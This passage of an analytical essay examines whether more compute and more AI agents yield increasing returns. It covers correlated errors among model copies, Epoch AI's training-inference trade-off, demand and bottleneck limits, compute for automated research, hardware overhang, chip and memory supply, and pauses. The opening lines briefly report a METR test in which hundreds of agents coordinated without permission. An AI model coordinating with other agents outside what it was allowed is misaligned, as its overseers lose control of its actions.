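Companies already run far more agents at once. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on one of its internal platforms. That number doesn't show how many were working on the same thing, or how much they achieved together. Agents can also coordinate without permission. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had done so in a test.

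### Votes from copies of one model

An operator can also make an answer more reliable by giving extra copies the same question and taking the most common answer. This works well if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If the errors of 101 copies were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 always gave the same answer, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

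Real copies fall somewhere in between. For numerical estimates, such as the cost of a bridge, a simple formula gives the value of partly independent answers. If N estimates are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, then

**equivalent number of independent estimates = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

This is Amdahl's law again, with the correlation ρ in place of s. When ρ is 0.1, averaging the estimates of a thousand copies is as accurate as averaging about 9.9 independent estimates, and no number of copies can match more than 10.

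Voting can remove random errors, such as an arithmetic mistake that one copy makes and most others don't, but not errors that come from the weights all the copies share. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on short programming problems in which results kept improving as teams grew to five agents, because votes could cancel out individual errors. In long tasks, an early error can affect every later step before the agents vote.

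In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents working independently succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% for single agents. The researchers attribute this partly to agents repeating each other's errors with nobody to correct them. The result is not evidence against voting, because these teams did not vote, and the final step only joined their answers together. The experiment's finding that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times refers to extra work visible in the records of the runs. The share of tasks they failed was only about 1.2 times that of single agents.

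Copies can catch each other's mistakes when they have different information or different instructions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Sumner had at least two other copies of Claude review each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning. One found code that would have released the same memory twice, an error the compiler had accepted.

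A second reviewer adds less if it tends to miss the same bugs as the first. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of the bugs, both will miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same ones, 20% will still get through. Sumner also had Bun's tests, which run the program and compare what it does with what it should do, so they don't depend on a copy of Claude noticing the problem.

An operator could instead mix models from different developers, but mixed teams have problems too. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model, while the decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. In the survival game, Tessera and colleagues found that mixed teams made more progress on ordinary tasks but coordinated less well. Neither result shows how much different models' errors overlap.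 The overlap could be large, since developers train their models on much of the same public text.

An operator can estimate how much the errors of the copies, or of different models, overlap by giving them questions with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. Without such a test, the operator can't tell whether agreement among a thousand copies is strong evidence that an answer is right or little better than the answer of one copy.

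## Whether doubling the hardware more than doubles the output

Epoch AI argues that doubling the number of chips could more than double the output, because the owner can use the extra chips both to run more copies and to train a better model, which improves the work of every copy. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many", and its short derivation is the strongest form of the returns premise. If copies repeat each other's mistakes and large teams get in their own way, those effects alone should make the output less than double.

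### Train once, deploy many

A country with twice the people and twice the machines makes twice as much, and it also has twice as many researchers, whose discoveries everyone can use. AI systems can benefit from discoveries in the same way, and from copying.

To put a number on the effect, let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used to run it. Output, f(T, I), is the amount of some fixed kind of work, such as lines of code of a given quality. Epoch AI makes two assumptions:

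1. Twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies, which do twice the work. So f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the work that the model gets out of each unit of inference compute.
2. Training and inference compute trade at a constant rate. A developer who divides the training compute by any number x can keep output the same by multiplying the inference compute by x^c. So f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

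The exponent c determines how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. If c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to do the same work, but if c is 0.5, it needs only about three times as much.

Since the second assumption holds for any x, it also holds when x equals T. The training compute then becomes T/T, or 1, which gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, the right-hand side is g(1) multiplied by I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant,

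**output is proportional to I × T^c**

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. With c = 1, that is four:

| Use of the extra chips | Training compute | Inference compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More copies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A better model | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Ord's rule of thumb, in which ten times the inference compute replaces five times the training compute, implies a c of about 1.4. Ruiloba Portilla's results on science questions suggest a lower value, about 0.65. Ten times the training compute cut the number of tokens to a fourteenth, but each token takes about three times as much compute on the larger model, so inference compute falls only four- or fivefold. Any c above zero gives increasing returns, and across this range doubling all the compute would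 multiply output by between three and just over five.

The trade works only over a limited range. Epoch AI typically sees it span a few orders of magnitude, and on HealthBench extra tokens barely helped. But a limited range can still allow increasing returns. Suppose c is 1 and the trade works only while training compute is between 0.1 and 10 times inference compute. A company starts with one unit of each. It first raises inference compute to ten units and gets ten times the output. It then trains a model with ten times the compute and goes back to one unit of inference compute, which leaves output unchanged. Finally, it raises inference compute to ten units again. The company now has ten units of each and a hundred times its original output. It stayed within the permitted range throughout, and it can repeat the process.

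The process has to stop eventually, because otherwise a company with enough chips could generate a token of text with less than one FLOP. GPT-5 is far from that limit. It uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token on Epoch AI's estimates, so with c = 1, reaching one FLOP would take 37 to 39 doublings of training compute. For any particular job, a practical limit will come much sooner, when more training no longer makes the model noticeably better at it, as with a model that already copies invoices into a ledger without errors. For this reason, Epoch AI claims increasing returns only for some number of doublings, which depends on the task.

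### Chips that make chips

Epoch AI also imagines an economy in which AI systems manufacture the chips they run on. K is the stock of chips, and the economy uses a share q of them for training and the rest for inference. Then

**chips added per unit of time = (1 − q) × K × T^c**

**training compute added per unit of time = q × K**

The chips never wear out, and they are the economy's only capital and only product. If training didn't improve the models, each doubling of the stock would take as long as the one before. Because training does improve them, each doubling takes less time than the last. In Epoch AI's example, c is 1, half the chips do training, and K and T both start at 1. Solving the equations shows that if the first doubling took a year, the second would take a little over seven months and the third about five, and the stock would become infinite exactly three years after the start.

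(Epoch AI explains the acceleration informally by saying that T doubles whenever K does. In these equations, T eventually grows only about 1.4-fold each time K doubles, so the acceleration is real but slower than that remark suggests.)

The stock of chips cannot become infinite, so at least one of the assumptions must fail at some point. Epoch AI calls many of them unrealistic and offers the example only to illustrate a tendency. Even setting aside how fast factories and power stations can be built, there are reasons to doubt that output would grow this way.

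### Demand and prices

Copies of an AI that work on a shared project lose some output to coordination. Total output therefore stays proportional to the number of copies only while there are enough separate jobs that somebody wants done.

Epoch AI sets price effects aside in its derivation, but they matter to whoever pays for the chips. Suppose a translation company doubles its hardware and produces four times as many translations. To sell them all, it probably has to lower its price. Economists describe buyers' response by the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant,

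**revenue is multiplied by 4^(1 − 1/e)**

With an elasticity of 2, the price halves and revenue doubles, so revenue only keeps pace with the hardware. With an elasticity of 1, revenue doesn't change. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to a sixteenth and revenue falls to a quarter. Customers still get four times as many translations, but the company has less money to double its hardware again.

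Past spending on computing offers some evidence about demand. In an article about spending on AI compute, Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Until 2000, buyers responded by spending more, which raised computing hardware from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1%. The share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% by early 2025. One possible reason is saturation, since a second phone adds little for someone who can only use one at a time.

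AI has so far looked more like computing before 2000. The compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance fell about threefold a year, yet spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI expects this pattern to continue if AI can replace workers, because wages make up about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times computing hardware's share. It accepts that demand could level off, as it did for phones, if AI remains a tool like a chatbot. The case for increasing returns is therefore much better for systems that can do whole jobs, but those systems are also the least certain to exist.

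### When other inputs stay scarce

A drug company might use AI to design compounds and a laboratory to test them. If every new drug takes a fixed amount of design and a fixed amount of testing, a hundred times as much design work produces no more drugs unless the laboratory also grows. Economists call such inputs complements. In practice the company would have some flexibility, since better designs would let it skip the least promising tests.

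The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. A standard formula, with equal weights for the two inputs, is

**output = (½ × AI work^ρ + ½ × laboratory work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

The table shows output when laboratory work stays at 1 and AI work rises from 1 to 100, and then without limit. Output starts at 1.

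| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 100 times the AI work | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

Even if Epoch AI's formula is right about the AI work, doubling the chips may not double the number of drugs. If doubling the chips quadruples the design work and σ is 0.5, the number of drugs rises by only 60%. To get more, the company has to expand the laboratory or find a way for AI to do the testing.

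### Software written and software shipped

Programming is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because AI writes much of the code and people still do much of the remaining work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

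The gains shrank at every stage from code to product. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests (proposed changes that someone else reviews before they become part of the program). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output at one stage and the human effort at the next (top row of the table above).

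A count of releases may understate the gain, since a release can contain one new feature or twenty. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be helping more.

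*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they completed each month within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Part of this rise came from changes that affected all developers. After allowing for those changes and comparing each developer before and after adopting AI, the paper estimates that adoption led developers to open 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

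The company's spending gives a rough idea of the returns to compute. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of this money probably replaced spending on Cursor, an older tool that the company was phasing out. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Even so, these figures show little sign of increasing returns.

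The bottleneck was review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes more often, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure would miss problems that build up slowly.

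So a company can ease a bottleneck by giving the task that causes it to AI as well, but that may not be enough. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would consider such delays normal. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came only after they had rebuilt their factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor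 expect people and institutions to set the pace for AI too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. If they are right, extra chips will do little to shorten the delays.

The company studied by He and colleagues fits this account well. It put no limit on AI use, and its chief technology officer wanted to double output, yet doubling it took ten months, with gains that grew as each developer gained experience. In code repositories from before 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues compare the case with the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised around them. If compute had been the main constraint, a company with no limit on tokens should have reached its target much sooner.

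But ten months is much shorter than several decades, and the company handed much of its code review to machines in that time. The companies that build AI may also be able to move faster than everyone else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate inside a few companies before hospitals or law firms had changed anything. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks, where people would need years. Neither work was a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor, and Davidson's point assumes systems far better than today's. Together they still give good reason to think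 AI research may not repeat the history of electricity.

### Experiments in AI research

If AI systems could do everything that human AI researchers do, the algorithms they found would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers. If each round of improvement came faster than the last with no new hardware, the result would be what Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion. The obvious obstacle is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

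Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a lack of compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies moved strongly towards compute, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On that estimate, researchers and compute are good substitutes, and an intelligence explosion is at least possible.

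Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models had grown so much that the price of each experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could set it off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

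The available data don't show which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used far more compute for experiments than for training in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

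Davidson wrote his note a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, in reply to an argument from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. With equal weights, this means that even unlimited AI labour could never make research more than about five or six times as fast as today. Davidson accepts the arithmetic but doubts that a figure from factories applies to AI research:

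- The studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one, progress would be six times as fast.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.

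One objection to the last point is that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is his best evidence, since it comes from AI research itself. He concludes that the ceiling is probably at least 30 times today's speed, so compute would become a serious bottleneck only late in an explosion. In what he calls a rough note, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

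His argument has more trouble with algorithms that show their advantage only at scale, such as those that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

**capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T**

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more compute. If real algorithms behaved even partly like this, a feedback loop that relied on software alone would weaken, however good the AI researchers were.

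Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Much therefore depends on whether AI keeps getting better at tasks that only people can do now, as well as more efficient at those it can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two kinds of improvement separately, but leaves out the compute needed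 for experiments.

### How strong the research loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would speed up even if the company added no staff or chips. This requires

**return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1**

The first term is estimated at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Nobody has measured the middle term well, but it has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1. This means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Below that threshold, AI still helps, but progress without new staff or chips would gradually slow down.

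To estimate how strong the loop is now, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a later Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks, while research depends on compute as well. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

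This conclusion depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement counts. Changing only that term lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. A slower estimate of 2.5-fold a year raises the threshold to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

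An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half the compute. By Amdahl's law, making one step a hundred times as efficient only about doubles the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with the largest gains where a computer can easily check the result. They would like AI companies to measure how much each new model adds by running randomised trials that compare how much research people get done with more and less capable models.

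## How suddenly compute can be added

An AI company could raise its output suddenly, even without better algorithms, if it could use many more chips to train or run a model. How quickly it can do this depends on where the chips come from. A company can switch its own chips to a new job in days, but getting chips that others are using takes months. The world's total stock of chips grows only as fast as factories and power supplies allow.

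### Hardware overhang

*Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a scenario in which computers keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. When someone finds them, there could be a "computing overhang", a huge amount of cheap computing power to run the new system on, and its copies could soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the more common name, "hardware overhang", and also describes the opposite case, in which the software is found while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful systems stay rare for a while.

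Events have not followed the 2014 scenario very closely. Language models became capable largely because companies bought more and more hardware to train them, so there was no large stock of idle computers for new algorithms to use. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book, had expected something like this. The commenter argued that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project will probably be using a lot of it well before its system reaches human level.

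A narrower overhang remains, because training a model takes much more hardware than running one copy of it. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on eight. If that is right, the training chips could hold 1,250 copies of the weights, each serving many users at once. The gap also widens as models grow, because a model three times the size takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

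### How fast OpenAI's fleet has grown

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, and it did so in terms of electrical power. From these disclosures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The last figure could be from 1.25 to 2.2 million. Power use roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, and newer chips that do more computing per watt account for the rest of the growth in computing capacity.

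The fleet therefore grew about 17-fold in two years, doubling roughly every six months. Any sudden addition should be compared with this rate. If OpenAI doubled its chips overnight, it would have the fleet it could otherwise have expected about six months later.

The table shows what each source of chips could have added for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | Time needed | Possible gain |
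|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own research and training chips | days | about twice the compute for running models, once |
| Chips that others are using | months | at most 7 to 10 times the fleet, once |
| Newly built chips | years | about fourfold a year so far |

### Chips from training and from other users

When a training run ends, its chips can start running the new model almost at once. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development, which includes training. By stopping all research and training, OpenAI could have roughly doubled the number of model copies it ran.

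A single training run frees much less compute when it ends. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the same was true in 2025, they took 5% of all its compute, and moving that to inference would have increased the compute for running models by a tenth. A run that used the full year's share in three months would have occupied four times as many chips, and freeing them would have increased inference compute by about 40%. The gain would be smaller if developers used different chips for training and inference, as *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* predicts.

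Karnofsky argued that the hardware used to train an AI system can then run a huge number of copies of it. The number of copies of the new system does go from zero to as many as the chips can hold, but a company like OpenAI is already running a great many copies of its previous model.

A developer could add even more compute by taking over other people's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Taking over all the others would have multiplied its fleet by seven to ten at most. At its usual rate of growth, OpenAI would reach the same size in about a year and a half.

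Actual takeovers have been much smaller. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, and part of another. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Its quarterly spending on compute reportedly doubled in three months, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, so a developer with enough money can grow quickly by renting. But the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the same year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. A company that tried to rent most of the world's chips would push the price up much further.

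Google could add the most compute without renting any. It owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and Google DeepMind probably uses less than half of Google's share. Google could give DeepMind two or three times as many chips as it has now by taking them back from cloud customers and its other products. It would probably have to break contracts, and it would lose the income from those customers.

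As the leading companies grow, less of the world's compute is left for them to take over. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their fleets each year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow no faster than the world builds new chips.

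Bostrom's book suggested that a project might increase its compute by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. A project with a thousand chips could still do this, but a company that already has a tenth of the world's supply could not.

### Limits on new chips

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, growing about 10% a month. Some sold chips are always waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were working. Installing the rest immediately would have raised the working total by between a quarter and two thirds. But owners already have a strong incentive to install chips quickly. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks.

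Memory is probably the tightest limit on making more AI chips. They need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast kind of DRAM, which is the standard working memory in computers and phones. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, and AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the supply in 2026. Even if data centres took all the rest, they would get only about 40% more memory.

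New memory factories take years to build. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports a forecast that DRAM capacity will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, and that the manufacturer SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports a smaller commitment, with long-term contracts covering over half of the company's planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, and says that a $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030.

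Manufacturers can also shift more of their DRAM production to HBM. HBM's share could rise from 20% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027 and almost 40% by 2029, according to Engadget. If it reached 35% in 2028 and total DRAM capacity had grown by half, HBM output would be about 2.6 times that of 2026. The computing power of newly installed AI chips grew slightly more than that, 2.7-fold, in 2025 alone. Better chips can do more with the same memory, so compute may still grow faster than memory output, but it will be harder to keep tripling the stock of compute every year.

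Chip manufacturing capacity is scarce, as well as memory. In *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, Chen (2026) reported in July that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, was short of capacity both for its most advanced chips and for CoWoS, the process that joins processors to their memory.

Data centres then need electricity, and announcements are a poor guide to how much they will get. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the rise, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*. By comparison, OpenAI's fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Developers apply early, and for more than they need, because they could lose their place in the queue if they wait. Many of these projects lack a committed customer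 or full financing.

Money could become a limit too. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer grow through takeovers, increasing their compute fourfold a year would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

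Chip makers have reasons to be careful about expanding. SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in 2023, when memory prices collapsed, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, points to the risk of overcapacity after the current shortage. If demand for AI fell just as the new factories opened, the world could end up with the large stock of cheap, idle hardware that Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined. Adding compute suddenly would then be much easier than it is today.

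### Busy chips can change jobs

For now, few chips are idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it relies partly on Google's token counts, which mix small and large models. But Anthropic has lowered customers' usage limits at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests a real shortage at peak hours and some spare capacity outside them.

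A company can redirect chips that serve paying users, but doing so is expensive. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching a rate of $45 billion a year. Turning away every customer for a month would have cost it just under $4 billion, plus later revenue from customers who didn't return. A company might accept that loss if it expected a new system to give it a decisive lead.

A more efficient algorithm avoids the problem because it lets every existing chip do more work. If new software halves the compute needed per token, 1.7 million H100-equivalents can do the work of 3.4 million without new contracts or factories. This is probably the best argument that a large jump could happen within days. However, most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested produced less than a twofold gain.

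### Jumps in other technologies

The history of technology offers some evidence on how common sudden jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a quantity has been growing by two units a year and suddenly gains 200 units over five years, it has made a hundred years' progress in five, so it is 95 years early.

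They found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Since they had picked trends in which they expected to find jumps, such jumps are probably rarer among technologies in general. Neither of the two AI trends they examined jumped ahead by even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network that helped to start the current period of AI research, won a competition in 2012, though they had only two earlier years to compare it with.

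These results are less reassuring than they seem because AI grows so fast. OpenAI's fleet has been quadrupling every year, a rate that would multiply it by about a million in ten years. If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip in the world overnight, it would have been less than two years ahead of its trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A jump too small for this measure can still leave other people very little time to react.

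Two of the ten events are especially relevant to compute. One is the SS *Great Eastern*, a ship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any before it (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It was that large mostly because of the ambition of one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. A single determined builder can therefore far exceed a trend in size, but may have little use for the result.

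The other is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to cross. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, all those gains in speed applied to the crossing at once. AI could produce a similar jump if models improved steadily at a job but were useless for it until they could do every part. Once they could, their owner could immediately use existing chips for the job.

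### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

The word "overhang" usually has a different meaning in debates about pausing AI development, where the worry is that developers could quickly train much larger models once the pause ended. Suppose a law stops the largest training runs from growing for two years, while developers' stocks of chips quadruple each year. When the law expires, a developer could immediately start a run 16 times as large as its last.

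AI Impacts contrasts this with a model in which progress resumes at its old rate, and concludes that the actual outcome would fall between the two. Developers learn from each run how to carry out a larger one, so skipping a step makes the next run less effective. AI products also bring in the revenue and investment that pay for more hardware, and a pause could reduce both.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for a technology whose progress had stopped for outside reasons and then caught up because its main input had kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted progress in 1939, but engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend.

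The article suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition that passed it usually still exists when the ban is due to expire. Investors and researchers move to other fields. And if the technology accounts for much of the demand for its input, banning it slows the input's improvement. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI companies now buy most of the world's memory.

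In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant found naval figures that seemed to show an overhang in American tonnage between the world wars, and perhaps in Italian tonnage, but not in the tonnage of the other great powers. Another estimated that the build-up took about four years for three doublings. By comparison, OpenAI's computing hardware doubled four times in two years.

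A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that after a three-year pause, a developer could get 64 times as much compute for the same money, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good at running AI as the last. That seems far too high, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, which would give a developer only about 2.2 times as much compute after three years.

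A growing stock of chips could matter more than cheaper chips, and whether the stock keeps growing during a pause depends on what the law forbids. If the law stopped only large training runs, companies could still sell access to their existing models. Demand for these services is growing fast, so companies would probably keep buying hardware, which they could use for training when the law expired. A law that also restricted the sale of AI services would cost the industry more, but it would reduce the demand for chips and so tend to leave a smaller overhang.

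An overhang would not by itself make a pause harmful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause would do more harm than good from the weaker claim that it would help less than people expect. Even if developers caught up completely, they would only reach the level they would have reached without a pause. Opponents of a pause therefore need another reason to think a late, sudden rise is worse than an early, gradual one. One reason, offered by AI Impacts, is that safety researchers would have less time to study the most advanced models and society less time to get used to them.

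### A whole fleet switched overnight

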